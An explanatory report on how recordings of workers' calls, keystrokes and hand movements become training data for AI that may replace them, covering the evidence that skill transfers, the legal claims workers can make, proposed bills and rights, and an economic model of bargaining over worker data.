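# Paying workers whose recorded skills train the AI that replaces them

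## How does a worker's recorded skill become training data for its replacement?

Companies have long recorded their workers, mostly to check on them. Call centres keep audio, warehouses keep scanner logs, and office software keeps a history of who changed what. Advances in artificial intelligence have made these records useful as training data, because a machine-learning system can learn to do something close to a task from examples of a person doing it. By 2026 employers and AI developers were collecting records for this purpose from office computers, sewing lines and kitchens, and some of the workers involved suspected that they were training the systems that would take over their jobs. Unlike older workplace monitoring, this raises the question of what companies owe these workers beyond their wages, if anything.

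*Recorded skill* is know-how that a machine can learn from a record of someone working, such as call audio, screen capture, motion video or a voice recording. A *contributor* is a person whose recorded or published work is in the training data.

### Skill that nobody can write down

Much of what a good worker knows is tacit, meaning the worker can do it but cannot fully explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in the 1960s by observing that people know more than they can tell. For example, an experienced support agent notices that a caller is about to lose patience and changes tone, but when asked for the rule, the agent gives only a vague answer about listening.

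Conventional programs do only what a programmer has spelled out, which for decades protected many jobs that depend on skills workers can't fully explain. In the 1980s engineers tried to get around this by interviewing experts, but interviews could capture only what the experts were able to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, recount that the engineers built "expert systems" from hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from these interviews, with limited commercial success.

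A machine learning system infers patterns from examples, so workers don't have to explain how they do their jobs. A recording supplies those examples by showing the situation, what the worker did about it, and often how things turned out. Because workers differ in ability, a system with enough recordings can learn what the good ones do differently, including habits they have never noticed in themselves. According to *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the top performers in customer support ask more questions before they offer a solution. They spend extra minutes at the start but avoid solving the wrong problem.

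### One call, step by step

For example, a small-business owner phones a software company because she cannot log in. She hears a message that the company may record the call for quality. The agent asks whether caps lock is on, works out that the problem is something else, and fixes the account. Afterwards, the customer rates the call highly in a survey.

The company stores the audio, and speech-recognition software turns it into a transcript that separates the two speakers. Text chats don't need transcribing. Each conversation then needs labels, which record what kind of example it is. The company already has most of them because it uses them to manage its staff: the length of the call, whether the agent solved the problem, the survey score, and the agent's ranking. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a text-chat system whose supplier used labels of this sort and gave extra weight to conversations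 that top performers had handled.

Training starts from a large language model that has already learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of general text, a stage called *pretraining*. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3, the model underlying the system in the study, on 300 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) for about $5 million. A pretrained model can write fluent English and discuss passwords in general, but it hasn't been trained on how this company's best agents talk to an angry accountant in tax season.

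*Fine-tuning* supplies that. It is further training on a smaller set of examples from the job at hand. The computer gives the model the conversation up to the moment the agent replied, checks how probable the model considered the agent's actual reply, and adjusts the model to make that reply more probable next time. In its standard form, the procedure looks for the settings that minimise

L = − Σ wᵢ · log p(replyᵢ | conversation so farᵢ)

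where p is the probability the model gives to the agent's real reply and w is the weight on that example. A reply with weight 2 pulls on the model as hard as the same reply would if it appeared twice with weight 1. Extra weight on the best agents' conversations therefore bends the model towards the way they work. Researchers call this general approach *learning from demonstration*: the system imitates recorded examples of someone doing the task, with no written rules. The demonstration can just as well consist of mouse clicks or hand movements.

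The supplier in the study then trained the system further to favour replies that showed empathy, cited the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language. Once in use, the system followed each live chat and showed the agent suggested replies and links to documentation. The agent could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

A system that answers customers by itself can learn from the same records. The company lets the model send its replies directly and connects it to the account software so that it can make fixes as well as describe them. The company then loses the person who catches the model's mistakes, which mattered a great deal with the technology of 2020. Agents in the study followed only 38 percent of suggestions on average, and the system typically made no suggestions in 30 to 40 percent of chats.

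### Does the skill really transfer?

The same study is the best evidence that it does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. Because training slots were scarce, agents on the same team got access at different times. The economists compared the change in each agent's output after access with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have the tool, adjusting for experience on the job. Managers chose who went first, which could have made the tool's effect look larger than it was. But an analysis designed to avoid this bias also found gains, as did a small randomised pilot.

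Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, a gain of 0.30 on a base of about 2. The gain was 36 percent for the least skilled fifth of agents and not significant for the most skilled fifth, whose resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

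The economists take this to mean that the tool passed the best agents' practices on to the others. Consistent with this, weaker agents' messages became more similar to those of strong agents after the rollout, though the economists call this result only suggestive. When software failures took the tool offline, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still worked faster than they had before using it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

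GPT-3 might have helped weak writers even without training on the company's chats, and the study did not test an untuned version. Still, the gains were largest on moderately rare problems, where the model had plenty of recorded examples and any one agent had handled few. That is roughly what one would expect if much of the gain came from the recordings.

The study did not measure replacement. The supplier designed the tool to assist, the agents kept the final say, and the economists had no data on wages or on the company's total demand for labour. They roughly estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. Whether it would cut those hours depends on how many more customers ask for help once help gets better. The study is good evidence that a machine can pass recorded skill from some workers to others. But models have become far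 more capable since GPT-3, so it is weak evidence about how much of the job a machine can now do alone.

### Three groups of contributors

Recorded employees, such as the support agents, do their ordinary jobs while their employer, or another firm with its permission, records them. Hired trainers are paid to produce training data by writing example answers, grading a system's output or filming themselves folding towels. Published authors, who here include artists, musicians and programmers, made their work public for other reasons, and AI developers collected it later.

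The main subject here is pay for recorded employees and hired trainers. Published authors have the longest history of organised payment, and their arrangements matter mostly as models to copy or avoid. The two main groups can overlap. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, reports that the American staffing company Instawork pays market vendors in Bengaluru to wear head cameras while they run their stalls. The vendors are doing their ordinary work and selling a recording of it at the same time.

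### Recorded on the job

The best-documented office case is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In April 2026 it told staff that it was installing software on US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional images of their screens. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) quotes the internal memos. Meta's models were poor at using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". This is learning from demonstration, applied to computer use. In a separate memo, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the larger aim was a company where "our agents primarily do the work" and people direct and review them. Meta was also planning to lay off 10 percent of its workforce from May 20. Both plans were part of the same push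 to reorganise around AI, but nothing in the Reuters article shows that anyone had lost a job because of the recordings.

Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. In June Meta let some staff request exemptions and gave employees a 30-minute pause button, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). Three weeks later, on June 22, it halted the whole programme because anyone in the company could read sensitive staff data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). By mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it came back. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta has not said whether it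 ever trained a model on the data, which complicates any calculation of what these employees are owed.

Meta told its staff what the recording was for, but some Indian factory workers heard other explanations. At a Pearl Global Industries garment factory in Gurugram, near Delhi, workers sewed with cameras strapped to their heads for part of April 2026. Visiting executives told them the cameras would monitor them during their shifts. Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* traces the cameras to Egolab.AI, a start-up that packages first-person footage for companies building robots. Workers said nobody had asked for their consent. An Egolab manager said the company had obtained it "in our own way" and did not elaborate. At another factory on the outskirts of Delhi, personnel staff said the cameras would impress clients and lead to pay rises. The India Forum's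 *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) recounts how a young tailor, Ankush Yadav, and his friends prised the cameras open, put the memory cards in their phones and found recordings of their hands and voices.

Egolab offered factories a report on labour efficiency in return for access, and a sample report included the daily cost of idle time to the owner. Elsewhere, factories received money for taking part, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, which summarises a Guardian investigation.

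Robots learn from such footage in much the same way the support tool learned from chats. Spandan Roy, a roboticist in Hyderabad, told Scroll that engineers extract the movements of objects and the angles of the hand's joints from the video and train the robot on them. More footage from more varied settings makes a better robot. It is unclear how soon such robots will replace a tailor. According to Scroll, training them takes billions of hours of good footage, and Build AI, the American firm that bought Egolab, had released about 100,000 hours by the end of 2025. Most of the Pearl Global workers doubted that robots would replace them, because they trusted in human skill. One of them granted that a shirt might be easy to stitch but questioned whether a robot would ever manage a coat.

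### Hired to teach

Other Indians film themselves knowingly and for pay. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes a housewife in Chennai who earns a little over two dollars per hour of video by slicing mangoes with a smartphone on her head. It also describes an engineering graduate who records herself folding towels about 90 times a day in a fake apartment.

AI companies and their contractors also hire professionals, including journalists, to train models in their own fields. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one reporter who has worked for Meta said that "AI would be the car and humans would be the fuel".

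Many of these trainers believe that their work will help AI replace workers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union with the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 longer interviews. Fifty-two percent of those surveyed believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their own. The sample is small, and the survey measured beliefs about replacement rather than replacement itself. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that many trainers expect AI to replace other people's jobs but not their own.

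### Contribution, loss and gain

A *ground of payment* is a reason a company might owe something to the workers it recorded. There are three possible grounds: the worker's contribution, the worker's loss, or a share in the gain that the system produced. Every scheme for paying recorded workers relies on at least one of them.

The contribution argument for paying workers is that they produced something valuable that their wages did not cover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues come close to this argument in their conclusion. They write that when conversations feed a training set, a worker's productivity includes the training data as well as the customers helped, and that future pay policies may need to reward workers for that data. This argument holds even if nobody loses a job.

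A claim based on lost work belongs to anyone the system displaces, whether or not they were recorded. Ponni, a 55-year-old who makes flower garlands on a Bengaluru roadside, was paid to record with a phone worn on her forehead. She told reporters, in a story carried by Dawn, that the problem would fall on the next generation, who might have to do work like hers. Those workers may have the strongest complaint, even though they will have contributed nothing to the data.

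The argument from gain is about who should share the money the system makes or saves. Managers at the software company thought the tool had probably raised some agents' bonuses, but warned that companies commonly raise targets once too many people meet them.

The three grounds for payment can favour quite different people. A support centre with 100 agents might train a model mostly on the calls of its best 20, then handle the same workload with 12 fewer staff. Payment for contribution would go largely to the 20, while payment for loss would go to the 12, who may well be newcomers with almost no calls in the training data. A share in the gain could go to all 100, or well beyond them. By industry estimates, about 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only 16 of the original 100 would still work there two years after the recording, and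 a company that wanted to pay for contribution would have to find the other 84.

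## What can recorded workers claim today, and what are they paid?

Workers who want to be paid for a contribution, compensated for a loss or given a share of the gain need a legal right to the money or a contract that promises it. Few recorded workers have either, as the former staff of Spirit Airlines found in 2026. The American carrier shut down in May and agreed to sell its internal data to Google for $10 million. *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) lists emails, spreadsheets, customer bookings and employee data among the contents. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that there are about 100 million emails and that Google intends to train AI models on the data.

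The flight attendants' union went to court, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal. Google then agreed to leave out medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, to strip identifying details from the rest, and to let an independent assessor check the result. The union withdrew its objection, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17. The concessions Smalley reports all concern privacy, and none gives the people who wrote the emails any of the $10 million.

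### Who owns a record of someone working?

Under the *work made for hire* rule in the United States, an employer owns the copyright from the start in anything an employee writes as part of the job, unless both have signed an agreement that says otherwise. Freelancers keep their copyright unless they sign it away or the work falls into one of a few categories, such as films and compilations.

In *Bridging the Workers' Data Value Gap in the Age of Corporate Automation*, Rättzén (2025) finds that British law also favours the employer, while in Germany, France and Sweden the employee is normally the first owner of the rights. In practice the difference is smaller, because employment contracts routinely transfer those rights to the company.

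Courts have long let employees take their general skill and experience to the next job, even if they learned it at the last employer's expense. Employees cannot take trade secrets, such as a secret formula. In the English case *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916), the House of Lords refused to enforce an engineer's promise not to work for competitors for seven years. Lord Shaw wrote that a man's skill and dexterity were his own and not his master's property. But nobody can stop others from using a general skill. A colleague who overhears a good support agent and copies her manner owes her nothing, because copyright does not cover ideas or methods.

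Keystrokes, mouse movements and the angles of a tailor's fingers fall between these two rules. They probably attract no copyright because they are not original expression, but once recorded in a file they are no longer just skill in someone's head. The company may own the recording of a call, but much of what a model learns from it, such as which question to ask first, is a method that nobody owns.

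In this gap, whoever holds the file has control. Contracts often add to the employer's control by giving it rights over all work products, whether or not copyright protects them. Recording therefore changes the worker's position without any change in the law, because the company now has a copy of a skill it could previously use only while employing somebody who had it.

### Old claims that almost fit

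Other parts of the law come close to each of the three grounds of payment. The closest to a share in the gain is *unjust enrichment*, a claim to recover a benefit that someone else gained at the claimant's expense and cannot fairly keep. A company that automates a job with its workers' records has clearly gained something, but Rättzén expects courts to answer that the workers received the wages they agreed to.

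Claims for losing the job are no stronger. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. British employers need a genuine redundancy, but needing fewer people to do the work is enough. Rättzén thinks it is unlikely to matter that the AI learned from the employee it replaced.

The best prospect is the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets authors claim extra pay when their work turns out to be worth far more than they received for it. Lawyers call this the *best-seller rule*, after the novelist who sold a hit for a small flat fee. Rättzén argues that it could apply to employees whose reports or designs become valuable training data. It would help only people whose records count as copyright works, which keystrokes and sewing do not, and it excludes people who write computer programs. Outcomes would vary from case to case.

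### Privacy protects the person, not the skill

European data-protection law gives workers more grounds for a claim. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using information about an identifiable person. Consent is one such basis, but only if the person gave it freely, and European regulators doubt that most employees can refuse their employer without fear. A company can instead rely on a *legitimate interest* that outweighs the worker's own. Rättzén considers it unclear whether this basis extends to automation.

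The GDPR also bars a company that collected data for one purpose from using it for another that is incompatible with the first. Compatibility depends partly on the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the company collected the data, and the consequences for the person. A call centre that recorded its agents to check quality would struggle to justify using those recordings to train AI to replace them, at least while the recordings still identify the agents.

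That last condition matters because the GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, and anonymising data does not remove the skill it records. A model trained on a chat without the agent's name still learns how she dealt with the customer. Voices are harder to disguise, so call audio may stay under the law for longer than text. Even while the law applies, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful.

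In *Data Laws at Work* (2025), the law professor Veena Dubal examines how EU rules work for employees. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, Dubal doubts that workers are independent enough of their employers to use individual data rights effectively.

Many American states separately protect voice and likeness through a *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In 1988 a federal appeals court sided with the singer Bette Midler after she turned down Ford's advertising agency and it hired someone to imitate her. The court limited its ruling to distinctive voices of widely known singers, so it would not help most support agents.

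Since 2025, California has refused to enforce some contract terms that let a digital replica of a person's voice or likeness do work the person would otherwise have done. It does so when the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union representing them. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill that would require replica platforms to let users revoke access to their replicas.

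A company can avoid most of this by giving its system a synthetic voice. The system can then use the agent's technique without imitating her voice.

### Bills of 2025 and 2026

California came closest to banning the practice. Assembly Bill 2027 would have barred employers from using a worker's personal information to train AI to "replicate, automate, or replace" a worker's job, and from selling the information for that purpose. Workers could have sued, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The official analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2027* (2026), includes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that the ban would also cover tools that help workers. The committee's staff partly agreed and suggested reconsidering the words "automate" and "replicate", since automating a dull task can make a job better.

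By then, the bill's author had already narrowed it from all worker data to personal information, a term that in California excludes de-identified data. An employer could perhaps have kept using the data after removing workers' names. The bill stalled in committee on May 14, as LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026) shows.

California passed other protections. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported the signing on September 30. The package limits automated firing, restroom surveillance and the collection of neural data, and requires employers to disclose some layoffs caused by AI, according to Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping and* (2026). That article does not list a ban on AI training.

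Washington state lawmakers are now trying a broader approach, partly because of the Spirit sale. Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, describes a proposed Worker Data Privacy Act, which has not passed, that would ban the sale of even de-identified records. The bill's sponsor, Mary Fosse, complained that employers can treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

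The EU's main recent laws do not settle the matter either. The AI Act of 2024 leaves member states free to protect workers more strongly. The Platform Work Directive, which states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, restricts the monitoring of people who work through apps but does not cover ordinary employees. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change that would favour developers by confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, with safeguards that include a right to object.

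### A second job for one wage

With so little existing law to rely on, several scholars have proposed new rights. In *AI and the hidden wage theft of automation training*, Valerio De Stefano, a Canadian law professor, starts from Meta's plan to record its employees' keystrokes. He argues that recorded employees do two jobs at once, because while doing the work in their contract they also produce material that may automate it. The employer pays nothing extra for the second job. De Stefano calls this a hidden double shift.

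A camera system from Netradyne films Amazon's delivery drivers as they work, and Netradyne has used such footage to build 3D maps of American roads. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, neither the drivers' job descriptions nor the consent forms they must sign mention training AI.

De Stefano wants the law to treat compulsory automation training as a substantial change to the job. In Canada, an employee can sometimes resign after such a change and claim the pay owed to a dismissed employee. He also wants employers to recognise workers' contribution as work and pay for it, and to stop reusing monitoring data for training unless workers have power over the decision.

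His argument is strongest on consent. Someone who took a job in 2015 did not agree to train software, and a wage set that year could hardly have allowed for it. The argument is weaker on price. Wages mostly pay for time, and as De Stefano notes, the second job adds no time to the day, so hours worked cannot be used to value it. A second full wage would also be far too much for records that are worth almost nothing. The argument is also weaker for new hires. Once employers state the practice in their contracts, they can say that the wage covers both jobs, and a worker without other offers will probably sign.

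### Rights that workers hold together

In *Data Rights for Workers* (2026), the American law scholars Pauline Kim and Rachel Leavitt argue that individual rights are the wrong tool, because data protection grew out of consumer privacy and ignores the ways in which workers are vulnerable to their employers (summarized in the Regulatory Review's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers*, 2026). All but one of 19 recent state data laws exclude workers, but Kim and Leavitt argue that extending the laws would not fix the problem. A customer can ask a shop to delete her records, but an employer needs complete personnel files. Companies also apply systems built on the data to the whole workforce, so what they collect from one worker affects all the others.

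Kim and Leavitt therefore want the law to recognise a collective interest in the data. Worker representatives could see what an employer collects and make the employer justify the purpose. Kim and Leavitt point to Germany, where employers must consult their workers about planned technological changes, but they do not propose a detailed model.

Their reasoning applies even better to recorded skill than to surveillance. In the support centre from the previous section, one agent who withheld her chats would hardly have affected a model trained on thousands of colleagues' chats, and only a large group could have made a real difference. The Spirit case also suggests that representation works, since the company changed its terms after the union objected.

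The union won privacy, though, and Kim and Leavitt's proposal likewise gives workers a say without setting a price. Most American workers have no union, and it is unclear whether workers' representatives would also speak for former employees or for workers at other companies whom the system displaces.

### Owning expertise

A property right in their expertise would bring workers closer to being paid for it. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual-property protection for worker expertise among nine policies that could steer AI towards helping workers. In the full text (The Hamilton Project, 2026), the three economists observe that few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them. They compare the present situation to the Napster era, when music piracy spread faster than the law could respond and creators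 lost income. They argue that ownership would give workers more control and protect their incentive to build skills.

They do not say exactly what a worker would own, which is the hard part. If a call-center agent owned her way of calming angry callers, she could presumably stop a colleague from using it, which the general-skill rule exists to prevent. She may well have learned it from a colleague or from the company's training course.

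A right in the recording would avoid that problem. Musicians and other performers already hold similar rights in recordings of their performances, separate from the composer's rights. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Belgium's national orchestra, that a state cannot automatically transfer those rights to the employer without the performers' prior consent. Lawmakers could give a recorded tailor or support agent a similar right. They would also have to stop employers from acquiring it through a standard clause on the first day of work, or it would soon pass to the employer, as copyright does.

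Another difficulty is that the same records can train a tool that helps workers and one that replaces them. One of the economists' own examples of good AI, a Schneider Electric tool for electricians and engineers, learned from documents that engineers had written and reportedly halved the time it takes to write a maintenance report. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans complains that he cannot tell what the term means, and California's lawmakers had much the same trouble with "automate". A right that applied only to replacement would depend on a use that the company may not have chosen when it made the recording. It would be simpler to apply the right to any training use and let the price vary.

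### "Firms have always learned from their workers"

Employers can reply to all three proposals that managers have always watched good workers and taught their methods to others. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who promoted "scientific management" in the early 1900s, told managers to collect workmen's traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules. Those workmen received no royalties. Much of the growth in wages since then has come from the spread of better methods, and companies might stop learning from their workers if they owed money for every lesson.

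De Stefano accepts the history but thinks that AI changes the scale and quality of what employers can extract. Software can follow every worker every minute, which no manager can do, and often the worker doesn't know what it collects. AI also differs economically from an apprentice, because a trained model can serve a thousand callers at once. An apprentice takes years to train, wants a wage and can leave for a competitor, so the experienced worker keeps some value.

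The reply is a good argument against any right that would make learning itself an offence, but it is weaker against a claim for payment, because both sides set the old wage on the assumption that copying a worker's skill was slow and incomplete. That assumption no longer holds. Some workers also have their pay cut. De Stefano describes an academic editor who corrected the work of new "assistant editors" and later discovered that they were an AI system. Her fee then fell, although she said that correcting the machine could take longer than editing from scratch.

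### What the market pays

Most recorded employees are paid nothing beyond their wages. The Spirit sale gives a rough idea of what they might be missing. Google paid $10 million for the archive, which is about 10 cents per email if the emails accounted for the whole price. At that rate, an employee who wrote 20 emails a day for a 250-day year would account for $500. That is an upper limit, because the price also covered spreadsheets, bookings and other records. But a bankrupt seller is in a poor position to bargain, so a healthy company might get more.

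People who knowingly record manual work for AI companies are paid, but not much. The Chennai housewife from the previous section earns a little over two dollars per hour of video. An hour of video can take more than an hour to make, and preparation often goes unpaid in this industry. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who averaged 22.7 hours a week, of which 7.8 were unpaid. With the same share of unpaid time, the housewife would earn about $1.40 per hour worked. That is close to the $1.32 an hour that some Kenyan workers received for labelling toxic text for ChatGPT, according to a 2023 *Time* report cited in Ajunwa's *AI and Captured Capital*.

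Data workers in the United States often lack ordinary job benefits. In the survey by the communications workers' union CWA, only 23 percent had health insurance through their employer. Professionals who train models in their own fields can negotiate better terms than people filming housework because their knowledge is scarcer.

In all of these jobs, the pay is usually a *buyout*, a single payment with nothing due for later use, whether or not the contract calls it that. A freelancer who signs over all rights in a recording generally cannot ask for more when the buyer finds a new use for it, and an employee's wage works the same way. Both agree to the amount before anyone knows whether the recording will end up in a failed prototype or in a system that takes over their job.

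## Why does a worker who sells recordings alone get so little?

Suppose a support agent legally owned the recordings of her calls, so her employer had to buy them before training an AI system on them. She would probably still get a low price, because hundreds of colleagues would be selling recordings of much the same calls and the employer could do without hers. Each colleague who sold would also make the system better at her job, which would weaken her bargaining position the next time she discussed her pay. Economists call an effect on people outside a deal an externality, and the harm that one worker's data sale does to other workers by making them easier to replace is a *competition externality*.

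The economists Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, built a mathematical model of the problem and ran an experiment on American workers. Danielle Li also worked on the call-centre study.

### One firm and two periods

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods, the present and the future. In each period, the firm bargains with each worker separately over a job and a wage. Each worker it hires then decides how much of her knowledge to use in the work. The most she can contribute is her skill, θ, measured in output, so a worker with θ = 100 who uses all her knowledge produces 100.

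When a worker and a firm negotiate, each side's *outside option* is what it would get without a deal. If they reach a deal, they share the surplus, which is whatever the deal produces beyond their combined outside options. The worker's share is γ, her bargaining weight. The model sets her outside option at zero, as if she had no other job to go to.

Without recording, the firm's outside option is zero too, because an empty chair produces nothing. The surplus is then θ and the wage is

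wage without recording = γθ

Now let the firm record the first period and train an AI on the records. The AI's quality, α, is the output the firm can get from a position with no skilled worker in it, either because the AI does the job or because an unskilled worker does it with the AI's help. With a skilled worker the position yields whichever is larger, θ or α. Without her it yields α. The deal adds only the difference, so if the firm owns the records, the second-period wage is

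wage when the firm owns the data = γ · max(θ − α, 0)

Two features of ordinary jobs stop the workers from protecting themselves by contract. The firm cannot pay for particular pieces of know-how, because it doesn't know what its workers know until it has recorded them. And neither side can commit in the first period to a wage for the second.

### Three identical workers

In this example, three workers each have θ = 100 and γ = 0.5. Their records are perfect substitutes, so the AI learns as much from one worker's records as from all three sets. The table gives each worker's second-period wage with a weak AI and with a strong one.

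| Who owns the records | AI quality 60 | AI quality 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody records | 50 | 50 |
| The firm | 20 | 0 |
| Each worker owns her own | 20 | 0 |
| The workers together | 50 | 60 |

The firm-ownership figures assume that workers do not withhold knowledge in the first period.

The weak AI is worse than every worker, so the firm never uses it. Output stays at 300, but total wages drop from 150 to 60 because the firm can now fall back on the AI. A company in this position could truthfully say that its AI had replaced nobody, even though its workers had lost 60 percent of their pay.

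Recording does much less damage to a worker who has no substitutes. Suppose the firm bargains in the same way with one worker instead of three, counting both periods equally and again assuming that she holds nothing back. If she takes the job, the weak AI will cut her later wage from 50 to 20. The firm can't get the records from anyone else, so her first-period wage rises from 50 to 80 to make up for that loss. She earns 100 over the two periods, the same as without recording. With the strong AI she earns 110. Cullen and colleagues note that a worker whose data were crucial could command such a premium.

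With three workers the premium disappears. The firm can turn any one of them away in the first period and train an equally good AI on the other two, so no worker can charge for her records in advance. Over the two periods, each earns 70 with the weak AI and 50 with the strong one, compared with 100 if there had been no recording.

### Keeping quiet

A worker who sees this coming has a reason to hide what she knows. She can leave her methods undocumented, discuss cases on a private phone or keep her AI prompts vague. Hiding takes effort, which the model counts as a cost c(k) that grows as her contribution k falls below θ. She chooses k to make this as large as possible:

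first-period wage − c(k) + ψ · γ · max(θ − α, 0)

Here ψ is the weight she puts on the future, and α rises with what she and her colleagues reveal. The firm has already fixed the first-period wage, so revealing more earns her nothing now and can only lower her later wage. Her only reason not to hide her skills is the effort that hiding takes.

Her choice also depends on her colleagues. If they have already taught the AI most of the job, hiding her skills protects very little. If two of the three identical workers reveal everything, the third gains nothing by hiding, so full sharing is a stable outcome and the firm-ownership row of the table can occur. But if two hide their skills, a third who reveals everything cuts her own later wage from 50 to 20, so hiding is also a stable outcome when it is easy enough.

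Withholding can also hurt the firm. Cullen and colleagues prove that the firm and every worker end up worse off than without recording if hiding skill is free and workers can hide all of it, each worker's records add something to the AI, and the AI never outperforms the workers. Every worker then contributes nothing in the first period. With three workers of skill 100, the firm earns 150 over the two periods instead of 300, and each worker earns 50 instead of 100. The firm and the workers would all gain if the firm could credibly promise never to train on the records.

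The model assumes that workers can hide everything they know at no loss to themselves, which is extreme, since few people can do a job while revealing nothing about it. It also assumes that when a worker hides knowledge, the firm loses the output that knowledge would have produced. That fits a tailor, who can hide her stitching only by sewing less. It fits a support agent less well, because she may solve a customer's problem just as quickly on an unrecorded line, and the firm then loses only the training data.

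Hiding a skill may also be getting harder. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* that when a job runs through an AI assistant, a worker may have to give up the assistant to withhold what she knows. In their example, a support worker replaces a poor AI answer with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs both versions and a quality team approves the better one. The assistant can then look up the approved answer as an example, and the pair can help to tune the next version. To keep that judgment to herself, the worker would have to let the poor answer go out.

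### Owning your own records

In the model, individual ownership removes a worker's motive to hide her skills. She can bar the firm from using her data in the second period, and better records raise the value of the data she can sell, so her best choice is to share everything. Output recovers, and the firm gets the best AI it can train on its workers' skills.

The worker's wage depends on how much difference her agreement makes. If she refuses, the firm loses her and her records, but it still has the records of the other two workers. When the records are perfect substitutes, the AI is just as good without hers, so her property right has no market value. The surplus from a deal with her is again max(θ − α, 0), and she gets 20 or 0, as she did when the firm owned everything.

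Cullen and colleagues prove that each worker is worse off than if nobody had been recorded whenever at least three identical workers have perfectly substitutable data. This holds even if γ is 1 and workers take the whole surplus from every deal. With γ = 1 and the weak AI, each would earn 40 instead of 100.

Workers do worst when their records are perfect substitutes. If each worker's records instead add a separate 40 points to the strong AI's quality of 120, one worker's refusal leaves the firm with an AI of quality 80. Her agreement raises the output of her own position from 80 to 120 and that of each of her two colleagues' positions from 100 to 120. Her half of this surplus of 80 is 40, which is far better than nothing but still below the 50 she would earn without recording. On the same assumptions, the AI would have to reach a quality of about 129 before individual ownership paid her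 more than 50.

Real jobs fall in between. Support agents at a large company answer many of the same questions thousands of times, so their records are probably close substitutes for one another. A specialist who handles faults that nobody else sees has more valuable records to sell.

The model also overstates an individual owner's bargaining power, because it assumes that refusing takes the worker's data out of the AI. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that this is hard once a company has trained an AI on many people's records, because each person's contribution is spread across the AI's numerical settings. Retraining without one worker's data is expensive, and cheaper methods of making an AI "unlearn" something can damage its other abilities and are hard to verify. A worker who refuses after training can withhold little beyond her future records.

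### Selling together

Under collective ownership, the workers bargain as one union over both wages and data. If the talks fail, the firm has no workers and no records, so its outside option returns to zero. The union gets a share γ of total output. With γ at one half, that is 150 of the 300 produced with the weak AI, or 50 per worker, and 180 of the 360 produced with the strong AI, or 60 per worker. The firm gets everyone's records or none, so it can no longer use one worker's records to strengthen its position against another. As under individual ownership, workers have no reason to hide anything.

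With the strong AI, the firm earns 180 under this arrangement, compared with 150 without recording and 360 if it owned the records itself. So it has little reason to offer collective ownership unless it expects its workers to withhold a lot.

In the model, workers jointly control both wages and data, and the example shows that control over data matters more. If a union bargains over wages after the firm has already acquired the records, the firm can still produce 180 with the weak AI when the union's members walk out. Only 120 is left to share, and each worker gets 20, as before. With the strong AI the union gets nothing. A group that controls only the records, while each member bargains over her own wage, would not sell to a firm with the weak AI, because the sale would add nothing to output. Wages would stay at 50. With the strong AI a sale adds 60 to total output, and the group can ask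 for the 150 its members would otherwise have earned plus half the gain, which again comes to 60 each. A union that negotiates good pay but lets the recording go ahead may have little left to bargain with at the next round.

Collective refusal is also easier to enforce than one worker's refusal. Companies often customise a general model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, on their own records. Ekelhart and colleagues observe that a company can delete a whole adapter but cannot separate out individual workers' contributions to it. A group can therefore demand a deletion that the company could not carry out for one member.

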